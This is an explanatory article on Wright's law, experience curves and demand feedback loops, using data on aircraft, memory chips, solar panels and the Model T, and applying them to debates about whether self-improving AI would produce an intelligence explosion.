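# Organizational learning curves and what they imply for self-improving AI

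## What a learning curve is and why it is cited in the debate about self-improving AI

A learning curve is a graph or formula that relates the cost of making one more unit of a product to the number its maker has already produced. In factories the cost usually falls as that number rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. The fall is regular enough that aircraft manufacturers and military planners have long used it to forecast labour and prices. Learning curves now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence because some researchers expect AI systems that help build better AI systems to set off runaway progress. Industrial firms have also improved through their own work, for at least a century, without any of them setting off such progress.

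### Wright's airplanes

The classic learning curve comes from Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted cost, or one component of it, against the sequence number of the airplane. The points formed a falling curve that flattened out when plotted on ordinary paper, and a straight line on logarithmic paper, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Wright had few data points. After years of collecting them, he had one series that ended before the 150th airplane and another that ended before the 40th.

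Wright was probably not the only person to notice the pattern. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, says Wright began his studies in 1922. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, repeats a report that the commander of an Ohio air base noticed it in 1925.

Wright also offered three causes. Workers become more proficient, helped by having fewer changes to disconcert them. The time spent setting up machines and fixtures spreads over more airplanes. And as tooling and standard procedures accumulate, the factory can manage with less skilled labour. Mishina points out that this list closely matches Adam Smith's explanation, in 1776, of why ten workers in a pin factory could make 48,000 pins a day: dexterity, less time lost in passing from one task to another, and labour-saving machines. But Smith was explaining the benefits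 of scale, meaning a high rate of output, so Wright's list makes it harder to read his line as a record of learning. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts only one of the three causes as unambiguously organizational learning (presumably the workers' proficiency). The other two fit economies of scale just as well.

Thompson notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Others did, and by the time *Learning Curve Theory as Applied to Production Costs* (1956) appeared, it was the popular name in the aircraft industry. Colasuonno still preferred "progress curve", arguing that nobody knew how much of the fall in cost came from workers learning and how much from management, engineering changes and simpler methods.

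### The formula and the 80% curve

Cumulative output, x, is the total number of units made so far. It serves as a stand-in for accumulated experience, which nobody can count directly. Wright's law is the claim that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative output:

c = a·x^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the xth unit, a is the cost of the first, and b is the learning exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log c = log a − b·log x. This is a straight line with slope −b, which is why Wright's points lined up on logarithmic paper.

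Each time x doubles, cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from 5,000 to 10,000. The learning rate is the share by which cost falls at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), so a larger b means a higher learning rate.

Engineers usually name a curve by the share of cost that remains, so an "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%. Its exponent b satisfies 2^(−b) = 0.8, which gives b = log(1/0.8) / log 2, or about 0.32. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, approximated b as one-third in its study *An Airframe Production Function*, which treats the "Minus One-third Curve" and the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" as the same thing.

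Suppose the first airplane costs 100. An 80% curve then gives these figures:

| Airplane | Cost | Saving since the row above | Extra airplanes it took | Saving per extra airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 4 | 3.2 |

Each doubling of output takes a fifth off a cost that is already lower, so the saving shrinks, and each doubling requires twice as many extra airplanes as the one before. The saving per extra airplane therefore drops by 60% from row to row. This matters little until production is well advanced, since the tenth airplane already costs less than half as much as the first. For cost to fall tenfold, x^(−b) must equal 1/10, so x must equal 10^(1/b), which is about 1,280 when b is 0.32 (more exactly, 0.3219). The manufacturer therefore reaches a cost of 10 at roughly the 1,280th airplane, and would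 reach a cost of 1 only at about the 1.6 millionth.

These figures depend heavily on the exponent. With RAND's exponent of one-third, the tenfold fall would come at airplane 1,000. Hirschmann found steeper curves where people set the pace than where machines do, and put largely machine-paced work at around 90%. On a 90% curve, the tenfold fall takes about 3.8 million times the initial experience.

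Accounts of Wright's paper disagree about which cost he meant. Colasuonno thinks he plotted the average labour cost of all airplanes built so far, and credits J. R. Crawford, who worked on Second World War data, with the switch to the cost of each individual airplane. Mishina thinks Wright intended the cost of the Nth airplane from the start. The choice makes little difference to the slope. If the average cost over x units is a·x^(−b), the total cost is a·x^(1−b), and after the first few units the cost of the next one is close to (1 − b) times the average. On an 80% curve, the line for individual units is about a third lower than the line for the average and nearly parallel to it.

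### From the telegraph operator to the firm

The idea of a learning curve started with individuals. *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1995) traces its formal study to 1899, when the psychologists Bryan and Harter published measurements of people learning to send and receive Morse code. After ten months the operators were four or five times as productive as in their first month. This kind of improvement is easy to explain, because the operator knows the code better, recognizes its patterns sooner and works the key faster.

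With a factory, it is less obvious who or what has learned. Workers come and go, and much of the improvement is in jigs, layouts and schedules. Hirschmann responded by using "learning" more broadly. He took an industrial learning curve to describe the combined efforts of everyone involved in the task, including the tool engineers and technical staff whose job is to look for improvements, and he counted technological progress itself as a kind of learning. He found the curve even in oil refining, where the equipment does most of the work. This broader meaning makes the curve apply to far more activities, but it also makes practice harder to distinguish from research.

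The management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) built its business around what it branded the "experience curve". Thompson quotes its 1968 claim that costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of accumulated production and that the decline "goes on in time without limit". Yet BCG's 1973 review of the idea, *The Experience Curve*, conceded that the basic mechanism, like that of gravitation, still lacked an adequate explanation.

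The mechanism usually proposed is learning by doing, which is improvement that comes from production itself rather than from research, new equipment or larger scale. This is a stronger claim than Wright's law, which is only a correlation between cost and cumulative output. Learning by doing is causal, so it implies that if the same factory had built half as many airplanes by today, with everything else unchanged, today's airplane would cost more. Jovanovic and Nyarko give a reason to expect this. Some features of a technology can be written in a manual, but others depend on the particular materials, workspace and specifications, and people have to infer those from repeated production runs.

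Several processes other than learning from experience can produce the same curve. One is scale, which differs from experience in principle because two firms of equal size today may have very different histories, as Snyder (2024) points out in *Learning by Doing*. The two are much harder to separate in the data. Cumulative output is the sum of past output, and in most of the cases economists have studied, both cumulative output and the rate of output rose while costs fell. Mishina therefore doubts that statistics alone can determine how much each contributed. Jovanovic and Nyarko acknowledge that much apparent learning by doing results from costly investment when a product is new, in training the workforce, assigning extra engineers and getting the machines to run properly. Some costs would also have fallen anyway because technology elsewhere was improving.

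Jovanovic and Nyarko nonetheless conclude that learning by doing matters a lot, based on the number of real-world examples and the even larger number of experiments. Thompson accepts that the negative relation between unit cost and cumulative output is one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that there is insufficient direct evidence that it reflects organizational learning. Thompson's position seems stronger for firms, because adding more straight lines of the same kind does not resolve their ambiguity, and an experiment on a single person does not establish what happens in a plant with thousands of workers. Mishina's remedy is the detailed case study, which lets researchers examine what changed on the factory floor.

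### The intelligence explosion and the argument from firms

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known statement of this idea of runaway improvement dates from 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

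The argument relies on a repeated process in which one AI system creates a second, which creates a third, and so on (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Writers differ over how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. More commonly, it means any rapidly accelerating AI progress that AI systems cause by improving AI systems. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for instance, uses it for several years of progress compressed into one.

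Yudkowsky, whose *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* takes Good's paragraph as its starting point, treats the matter as one of growth rates under "cognitive reinvestment", that is, of what a system gains when it puts its intelligence back into becoming more intelligent. Put that way, the question is open to evidence from anything that reinvests its abilities, and firms do. The sceptical argument from learning curves can then run as follows:

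1. Firms use their abilities to improve their abilities. The people and methods that make a product are also what the firm uses to find better ways of making it.
2. The record of this improvement is a power law with shrinking gains, so that each further cut in cost takes more experience than the last.
3. In a century of such records, no firm has exploded.
4. An AI system that learns from its own work is a case of the same kind.
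5. So the improvement of such a system may be bounded too.

Every step can be disputed. Step 1 equates getting better at a task with getting better at improving. A plant that halves the labour needed to build a bomber has become better at building bombers, but the curve does not measure whether it has also become better at finding the next improvement, which is the ability Good's argument requires of the machine. The doubts about learning by doing also apply here, because if larger scale or bought-in equipment brought the cost down, the curve is not a record of self-improvement.

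One objection to step 2 is that a learning curve plots cost against units produced, not time, so the law alone does not determine how fast cost falls per year. A learning curve also normally tracks a single product. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that repeating the same task brings diminishing returns. Jovanovic and Nyarko similarly think that gains on any one process are probably bounded, so they attribute long-run growth to the invention of new processes. An AI developer that kept inventing new methods might keep starting new curves.

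Few people would dispute that step 3 is true. It is less clear what that fact is evidence of, because firms face obstacles that have little to do with how well they learn, such as running short of customers or losing experienced staff.

Step 4 is a choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is to go a certain way. Cunningham and colleagues offer the sceptic some support from outside the learning-curve literature. They observe that most technologies have feedback loops. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1% larger stock of technology raises the pace of new discovery by well under 1%, so progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. However, these estimates are for research rather than the production that learning curves describe. Proponents of an explosion can also answer that software that copies itself and works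 at machine speed is unlike a factory or a human research department.

"Bounded" in step 5 can mean either that progress keeps slowing but never stops, or that it stops at a ceiling. Wright's law on its own implies only that progress slows, because output per unit of cost, 1/c, equals x^b/a, which grows without limit as long as production continues. A sceptic who means that AI will hit a ceiling needs evidence of learning curves that went flat.

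## How a power law in experience looks when plotted against time

Because Wright's law relates cost to units and not to years, a forecaster who wants next year's cost needs a second assumption, about how cumulative output grows. If t is time in years, differentiating Wright's law gives

−(dc/dt)/c = b·(dx/dt)/x

The percentage rate at which cost falls is b times the percentage rate at which experience grows. On an 80% curve, where b is about 0.32, experience has to grow by roughly 3% to cut cost by 1%.

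### Steady growth

Suppose cumulative output grows at a constant rate g, so that x = x₀·e^(gt), where x₀ is the experience at the start. Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = a·(x₀·e^(gt))^(−b) = c₀·e^(−bgt)

where c₀ is the cost at the start. The power law has turned into an exponential: cost falls by the same percentage every year, at the rate b·g, for as long as the growth lasts. Each doubling of experience still requires twice as many units as the one before, but the firm now makes them in the same number of years.

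*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that steady growth in yearly output produces steady growth in cumulative output at the same rate. Suppose a firm's output has long grown by 25% a year, and it will make Q units this year. It made Q/1.25 last year, Q/1.25² the year before, and so on, for a total of 4Q. By the end of this year it will have made 5Q, which is 25% more. A new firm whose output grows at the same rate takes time to settle into this pattern. Its cumulative output rises by 125% in its second year, 69% in its third and 28% in its eleventh. So the cost of a new product falls faster per year at first, even if b never changes.

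Forecasters call a constant yearly percentage fall in cost a generalized form of Moore's law. The original version, from the chip engineer Gordon Moore, concerned the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. Wright's law instead ties progress to production, but both laws can hold at once if cumulative output grows exponentially, as McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) note in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*.

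Credit for this result usually goes to a 1979 paper by Devendra Sahal, who argued in the other direction. He started from two trends in time, cost falling at a rate m and cumulative output growing at a rate g:

c = c₀·e^(−mt) and x = x₀·e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting into the first gives

c = c₀·(x/x₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. The derivation doesn't assume that the firm learned anything. If a factory's costs fell 6.9% a year only because its suppliers kept selling it better machines, and its output grew 25% a year, its costs would fit an 80% curve perfectly. If output grew 10% a year instead, the same machines would produce a 59% curve, and the factory would appear to learn much faster.

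The two trends appear together in practice. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, collected figures on cost (mostly prices) and output for 51 products and technologies. Over 41 years, the logarithm of the cost of solar panels fell by an average of 0.121 a year, and the logarithm of their cumulative output rose by an average of 0.318. Sahal's formula gives b = 0.121/0.318, or 0.38, which matches the exponent they estimated by relating yearly changes in cost to yearly changes in experience.

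Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, accept that exponential growth in output reconciles the two laws, but they cite a finding that fits this account less well. In earlier work by Magee and others, performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. If patents measure accumulated effort, some of the steady yearly progress must come from elsewhere, such as advances in other fields. Patents are a poor stand-in for units produced, though, so the finding counts more against the idea that effort in general drives progress than against Wright's law.

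### Flat output

Now suppose the firm makes the same number of units, q, every year. Cumulative output is then x₀ + q·t, and

c = a·(x₀ + q·t)^(−b)

Once the firm has been producing for much longer than it took to build up x₀, the starting experience hardly matters and cost falls roughly as t^(−b), a power law in time as well as in experience. The percentage fall per year is b·q/(x₀ + q·t), which shrinks towards zero over time. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) makes the same point about products whose output has stopped growing. Each doubling of experience takes twice as long as the last. If the first takes 4 years, the next three take 8, 16 and 32, so four doublings take 60 years.

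Cost falls even more slowly when output shrinks. If a firm starts with four years' output behind it and then makes 10% less each year, its total future output will be only ten years' worth at the starting rate. Its experience can therefore never exceed 3.5 times the initial level. On an 80% curve, this means cost can never fall below about 67% of where it started, even though Wright's law itself has no floor.

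The data of Lafond and colleagues contain no example of either case, because they kept only products with growing output. Records rarely go back to a product's first unit, so they had to estimate how much experience existed when each series began. They assumed that output had always grown at its average observed rate, which makes starting experience equal to the first year's output divided by the growth rate. That is four times the first year's output at 25% growth and fifty times at 2%. At zero growth the estimate is infinite, so they dropped electric ranges, whose output had not grown. Exponentially falling costs are well documented for products with growing output, but the record is a much weaker guide to what happens when growth stops.

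### Twenty years on an 80% curve

Two hypothetical firms show how much output growth matters. Both start with a unit cost of 100 and experience equal to four years' output, and both follow an 80% curve. The first firm's output grows by 25% a year, and the second's stays flat. In the table, experience is measured in years of output at the starting rate.

| Year | Experience, growing firm | Cost, growing firm | Experience, flat firm | Cost, flat firm |
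|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 12 | 70 | 9 | 77 |
| 10 | 37 | 49 | 14 | 67 |
| 15 | 114 | 34 | 19 | 61 |
| 20 | 347 | 24 | 24 | 56 |

In the first year, both firms' experience goes from 4 to 5 and their costs fall by 6.9%. The growing firm's cost keeps falling by 6.9% a year, because its experience rises by 25% each year and 1.25^(−0.3219) is 0.931. The flat firm's cost falls by a smaller percentage each year, reaching 1.4% in the twentieth. After 20 years, the growing firm's cost is about 24% of what it was, and the flat firm's is about 56%.

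The two firms learn equally well. Their costs are identical at any given level of experience, and the flat firm would also reach 24 if it continued for about 343 years. Their records lie on a single line when plotted against experience, but when they are plotted against time, the flat firm appears to be running out of ideas while the other firm's record looks like Moore's law.

Wright's law and Moore's law describe the growing firm's costs equally well, but their predictions would differ if its output stopped growing. Moore's law would predict that costs keep falling by 6.9% a year, while Wright's law would predict the fading gains seen in the flat firm. Lafond and colleagues point out that if experience really causes cost to fall, a government can bring down the cost of a technology sooner by having more of it built, which would not work if cost depended only on time.

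### Why cumulative output looks smooth

Real output does not grow by exactly 25% every year, because recessions, strikes and rush orders make it fluctuate. Cost still falls roughly exponentially, because a year's production is only a small part of everything a firm has made.

Suppose the growing firm makes only half of what it planned for the year. Its experience rises from 4 to 4.5 instead of 5, so a 50% shortfall in output leaves experience only 10% short. The exponent b reduces the effect further, and cost ends the year at 96 instead of 93.

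Lafond and colleagues worked out how strong this smoothing is when output follows a random walk with an upward trend, meaning that each year's growth is g plus a random shock and the next year's growth starts from wherever output has ended up. Zadourian and Klümper (2017), in *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production*, write the result as a ratio of standard deviations:

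σ_x/σ_q = √tanh(g/2)

Here σ_q measures how much the yearly logarithmic growth of output varies, and σ_x measures the same for cumulative output. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(g/2), equals (e^g − 1)/(e^g + 1) and is below 1 for any positive g, so experience is always smoother than output. If output grows 25% a year, e^g is 1.25 and tanh(g/2) is 0.25/2.25, or one ninth. Its square root is one third, so the growth of experience varies a third as much as the growth of output. At 10% a year the ratio is about a fifth. Slower growth means more smoothing because past output then outweighs the current year's output by more.

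The formula is an approximation for small shocks. Zadourian and Klümper compared it with exact numerical results and found that it understates the variation in experience when shocks are medium-sized and overstates it when they are very large. It fits some products reasonably well. In Lafond and colleagues' data on black-and-white television sets, the standard deviation is 0.365 for yearly output growth and 0.093 for experience growth, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.079 for the latter. The fit is worse for solar panels, where experience varied about two-thirds as much as output, while the formula implies only 40%.

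Even so, for most of the 51 products, the growth of experience varied far less than the growth of output. Experience then grows at a nearly steady rate, and a curve fitted to experience is hard to distinguish from one fitted to time.

### What sets the pace for a firm

A learning curve that follows a power law is slower than an exponential per unit of experience, but not necessarily per year. In the figures of Lafond and colleagues, phenol, an industrial chemical, and the transistor have nearly the same exponent, about 0.85. Yet the cost of phenol fell by about 7.5% a year and that of transistors by about 39%, because cumulative output grew by about 9% a year for phenol and 79% for transistors. An exponent without a growth rate therefore gives almost no idea of how fast something is getting cheaper. Nor, by Sahal's argument, do the matching exponents prove that the two industries learned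 in the same way.

A power law in experience therefore does not by itself limit how fast firms improve over time, because that also depends on how fast they gain experience. If output is flat, the yearly gains keep shrinking, and if experience grows at a constant percentage rate, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If the growth rate of experience kept rising, cost would fall by a larger percentage each year, even though the firm would still be on the same curve.

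A manufacturer's growth rate depends on sales, labour and capital. After 20 years, the growing firm in the example has to find buyers for almost 87 times its original yearly output. If the cost in question is labour, each unit takes 24% of the original hours, but the firm still needs about 21 times its original workforce. It also has to pay for more buildings and machines, often before it has sold what they will produce. Another 20 years of the same growth would take yearly output to about 7,500 times the starting level, which few markets could absorb.

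When the market fills up, the growing firm becomes a flat one. Suppose its output levels off after year 20. It then has four years' worth of its new, much larger output behind it, just as the flat firm did at the start. Over the next 20 years its cost would fall from 24 to about 13, whereas continued growth would have brought it below 6. How soon the market fills up depends partly on the learning curve itself, since a cheaper product usually finds more buyers.

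## When lower cost raises demand: the condition for runaway growth

A manufacturer on a learning curve can create some of its own growth. Experience lowers its costs, which lets it cut its price. The lower price increases sales, and making the extra units adds experience. This loop can die down, continue at a steady pace or run away, depending on how fast cost falls with experience and how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure the buyers' response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when price falls by one percent.

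### Three regimes

Suppose price p is always the same multiple of unit cost, and yearly sales are proportional to p^(−ε). By Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−b), so price is too. Sales are then proportional to (x^(−b))^(−ε), which is x^(εb). If the firm makes exactly what it sells, yearly sales are also the rate at which cumulative output grows, so

dx/dt = K·x^(εb)

The constant K combines the size of the market, the markup and the cost of the first unit. The exponent εb is the loop strength. When experience rises by 1%, price falls by about b% and sales rise by about εb%. If sales rise by less than 1%, they grow more slowly than experience, so the percentage growth rate of experience falls. If sales rise by more than 1%, that rate increases.

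The equation has a different kind of solution in each case:

- When εb is below 1, experience ends up growing as t^(1/(1−εb)), a power of time. Cost falls as t^(−b/(1−εb)). This is faster than the t^(−b) of a firm with flat output, but the percentage gain each year still shrinks towards zero.
- When εb equals 1, experience grows exponentially, as x₀·e^(Kt), and cost falls by the same percentage every year without any outside help.
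- When εb is above 1, experience becomes infinite at time x₀/((εb − 1)·q₀), where q₀ is yearly output at the start. This is a finite-time singularity. No factory can make infinitely many units, so some assumption of the model must fail before that date.

The table shows three firms' experience as a multiple of its starting level. Each firm starts with four years' output behind it, so its experience initially grows at 25% a year.

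| Year | εb = 0.64 | εb = 1 | εb = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 20 | 18 | 148 | – |

A firm on an 80% curve facing an elasticity of 2 has a loop strength of 0.64. After 20 years its cost is about 40% of its starting level, compared with 56% for a firm on the same curve with flat output. But its experience is then growing only 9% a year, down from 25% at the start. For the first few years it looks much like the firm with a loop strength of 1, so it would be hard to tell from a short record which regime an industry is in.

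On an 80% curve, the loop runs away only if ε exceeds 1/b, which is about 3.1. The threshold drops to 1.9 on a 70% curve and rises to 6.6 on a 90% curve. Growth models of AI research use an equation of the same form, with AI capability in place of cumulative output.

### Adding outside trends

The loop equation leaves out everything that would have happened anyway. Costs also fall because of exogenous technical change, at a rate h, and demand also grows for reasons other than price, such as rising incomes and population, at a rate z. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, includes both. He counts as exogenous every cost reduction that does not come from the learning curve, including research and economies of scale. If output grows steadily at a rate g, price falls at the rate h + bg, and output grows at ε times that rate, plus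 z. Solving the two equations together gives

g = (εh + z)/(1 − εb)

rate of price decline = (h + bz)/(1 − εb)

With an 80% curve (b = 0.322) and an elasticity of 2, 1 − εb is 0.356. If outside factors cut costs by 1% a year and raise demand by 4% a year, output grows by 0.06/0.356, or about 16.9% a year, and price falls by 0.0229/0.356, or about 6.4% a year.

Without learning, output in this example would grow by only 6%, which is 4% from outside demand plus twice the 1% outside fall in cost. Learning multiplies that 6% by 1/(1 − εb), here about 2.8. Growth of 6% in experience cuts price by a further 1.9%, which adds 3.9% to sales growth. This extra growth cuts price again and adds another 2.5%, and so on. Each addition is 0.644 times the one before, and together with the initial 6% they sum to 16.9%.

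The multiplier becomes very sensitive as the loop strength approaches 1, as the next table shows for the same b, h and z.

| Elasticity | Loop strength | Multiplier | Output growth per year | Price decline per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 16.9% | 6.4% |
| 2.5 | 0.81 | 5.1 | 33% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 29 | 206% | 67% |
| 4 | 1.29 | none | no steady rate | no steady rate |

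These are continuously compounded rates. At an elasticity of 4, the formula would give negative growth, which makes no sense for a firm whose costs are falling and whose market is expanding. The formula assumes a steady rate of growth, and above the threshold there isn't one. To see why, let G be the growth rate of experience, which is yearly output divided by cumulative output. G changes in percentage terms by the growth of output minus G itself, so

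dG/dt = G·[(εh + z) − (1 − εb)·G]

When εb is below the threshold of 1, G converges to Nordhaus's rate, whether it starts above or below that rate. When εb equals 1, the second term is zero and G grows exponentially, so experience grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. When εb is above 1, the second term is positive and G becomes infinite at a finite date.

Outside trends therefore change the outlook for a firm with a weak loop. With no such trends, its growth fades. With them, it can grow at a constant rate forever, and much faster than the trends alone would suggest, but it still depends on them. If h and z fell to zero, growth would fade again. Nordhaus worked out these equations to show that estimates of b usually come out too high when h is left out, and he treated elasticities below 4 as the ordinary case. With the exponent of 0.25 that he used as an illustration,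 4 is exactly the runaway threshold. (His text gives εb as above 1 for those elasticities, evidently a slip for below 1.)

### Loop strength in real industries

Memory chips offer some of the best data, because their costs fall steeply and several economists have estimated the demand for them. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) lists estimates of the elasticity of demand: 1.6 for the early 1970s, 1.8 to 2.3 in a study from 1980, 1.8 in one from 1986, and 1.5 for one-megabit chips in the late 1980s. Irwin and Klenow used 1.8 and found an average learning rate of 20% across chips sold between 1974 and 1992. A 20% learning rate corresponds to an exponent of 0.322, so the loop strength is 1.8 × 0.322, or about 0.58, with a range of roughly 0.48 to 0.74 for elasticities between 1.5 and 2.3.

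Some individual chips came closer to the threshold. For the 16-kilobit chip, Irwin and Klenow estimated an exponent of 0.456, and an earlier study of that market considered elasticities from 1.4 to 2.2, so the loop strength would be between 0.64 and 1.0. For the one-megabit chip, an exponent of 0.269 and an elasticity of 1.5 give only 0.40. These figures are imprecise because Irwin and Klenow had no data on the firms' costs and inferred them from prices and market shares using an assumed elasticity. An error in the elasticity could therefore affect both the exponent and the elasticity used to calculate the loop strength.

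For other products, trends in price and output don't show on their own whether the product was near the threshold. In the solar-panel data of Lafond and colleagues, cumulative output rose about 2.6 times as fast as price fell, so if lower prices caused all the growth in sales, the elasticity was 2.6. But the learning exponent of 0.38 obtained from the same trends is the inverse of this ratio, so the product of the two is 1, as it would be for any industry. If outside trends contributed to the fall in price and the growth in sales, both ratios are too high and the true loop strength was below 1. Government subsidies, for instance, would count towards z.

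The Model T presents the same difficulty. The real price of Ford's car halved between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921 (Eli, Hausman and Rhode 2023, *The Model T*). Production rose from 10,660 cars in the first year to more than 900,000 in 1920. An 84-fold rise in output for a fourfold fall in price implies an elasticity of about 3.2, which on an 80% curve would put the loop strength at about 1. Other dates and prices give a different elasticity. *Cost and Production of Ford Vehicles, 1908-1924* shows the price falling from about $950 to $300 as output rose from about 10,000 to 2 million cars, which implies an elasticity of 4.6. But those prices are not adjusted for inflation, so they understate how much cheaper the car became and overstate the elasticity.

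Even 3.2 is probably too high. Ford had only just launched the car in the first year, and some later buyers would otherwise have bought another make. The car also suited people whom earlier cars had not. Eli and colleagues found that between 1908 and 1915 the number of cars per person rose by 840% in the least rural quarter of American states and by 2,050% in the most rural. They attributed this partly to a car that farmers could repair themselves and drive on unpaved roads. Those features would have raised sales at any price.

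A more recent estimate comes from the market for AI language models, where firms pay by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of performance that was state of the art in 2023 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but they estimate a short-run elasticity only just above 1. Their preferred estimate uses day-to-day differences in the price of the same model at different providers, so it includes customers who only switched provider. The response of the whole market is probably weaker. The long-run response could be stronger, since firms need time to build new applications around cheap tokens.

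Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use raises total consumption of it. The paradox requires an elasticity above 1, whereas a runaway loop requires one above 1/b, where b is the learning exponent. They don't give a learning exponent with their estimate, so the strength of the loop is unknown. But with an elasticity of 1.1, cost would have to fall by about 47% with each doubling of experience before the loop could run away through sales alone.

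### What stops a strong loop

A loop strength above 1 can't last, because sooner or later everyone who wants the product has it. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, work out what happens when a new product on a learning curve replaces an old one whose price stays put. If σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch between the two as their relative price changes, the new product's share of the market is

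S = 1/(1 + C·x^(−σb))

where C is a constant. While the share is small, it grows almost in proportion to x^(σb), just as in the loop equation. It then bends over into an S-curve and levels off at 1. A larger σb makes the S-curve steeper, so a stronger loop saturates the market sooner.

The elasticity of the share with respect to price in this model is σ·(1 − S), so it falls as the product gains share. With σ = 5 on an 80% curve, the loop strength starts at 1.6. If the total market has a fixed size, the loop strength drops below 1 once the product holds about 38% of it, and the firm's output is flat near full adoption. Elasticity also falls with adoption on many other demand curves. *A Behavioral Analysis of Learning Curve Strategy* (Sterman, Henderson and colleagues, 1995) uses a straight line relating price to the number of eventual buyers. On a straight line, each further 1% price cut is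 a smaller sum of money, so it adds a smaller percentage of buyers, and the number of buyers is limited even if the product is free.

Buyers can also come to care less about price. Model T production peaked in 1923 at over 2 million cars. Ford ended production in 1927 after the car's market share slumped. Clarke concludes in *Trust and power* that a low price had not been enough to sustain its sales.

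Materials weaken the loop because their cost doesn't fall with experience. Suppose a product costs 100 at first, of which 80 is labour on an 80% curve and 20 is materials at a fixed price. The effective exponent for total cost is then b times labour's share of that cost. With an elasticity of 4, the loop strength starts at 4 × 0.322 × 0.8, or 1.03. After one doubling of experience, labour costs 64 out of 84, and the loop strength falls to 0.98. After ten doublings, labour costs 8.6 out of 28.6, and the loop strength is 0.39.

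Even with plenty of buyers and cheap materials, a manufacturer has to build enough capacity to meet demand. Mercure (2012) uses *FTT:Power*, a model of the world's power stations, to describe an "avalanche" in which a technology becomes cheap enough to compete, sells more units, and becomes cheaper still. In the model, the new technology can spread only as fast as its industry can expand and old plants close. Even if every investor preferred it, the changeover would take as long as the old plants took to retire. Mercure puts the characteristic times of such transitions at 50 to 100 years.

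These limits have little to do with how well a firm learns, which weakens the inference from firms to AI, at least for AI systems that can gain experience without sales. But the estimates for memory chips suggest that the loop was mostly too weak to produce runaway growth even while there were still new buyers to win.

### Pricing for experience

In the loop equation, price is a fixed multiple of cost, but a firm that understands its learning curve has a reason to charge less. Each unit it makes today lowers the cost of every later unit, so the true cost of making one more is today's cost minus the expected future savings. Nordhaus calculated that, with a learning exponent of 0.2 and future savings discounted at 5% a year, the true cost was 39% to 51% below the current cost, depending on how fast output grew.

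*The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models how the learning curve affects competition. In Sterman and colleagues' summary, a firm that can keep its learning to itself and is sure of being first should produce more than would maximize its short-run profit. It then moves down the curve ahead of its rivals and keeps its costs below theirs. Later work found that this incentive is weaker when learning spills over to competitors or when future prices are uncertain. *How Efficient is Dynamic Competition* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2017) treats a low price as an investment in lower cost.

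A permanently lower markup raises K in the loop equation but does not change the exponent. With an elasticity of 2, a price 20% lower makes sales 56% higher at any given level of experience. The firm learns sooner, but a loop that would have died down still does. If the firm charges very little at first and restores its margin later, price falls less steeply than cost, which makes the loop weaker than εb suggests. Price can also fall more steeply than cost. Irwin and Klenow note that the first maker of a new chip has a monopoly and a large markup, which shrinks as rivals arrive. *Ford's Model-T* (Casadesús-Masanell, 1998) lists reasons unrelated to learning for changing a price over time, such as charging different buyers different prices at different times.

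A single firm can take customers from its rivals as well as attract new ones, so its sales respond to price more strongly than the industry's do. The gain of its feedback loop can therefore exceed 1 while the industry's stays well below 1, until the firm holds most of the market. This is the reason for cutting prices to win market share, a strategy that Sterman and colleagues credit with lasting advantages in synthetic fibres, bulk chemicals and disposable diapers. They also list many industries where it led to overcapacity and price wars, including televisions, bicycles and running shoes. In their simulations, cutting prices and expanding quickly stopped paying once demand changed fast and factories took time to build, because the cost of idle capacity could exceed the gains from learning.

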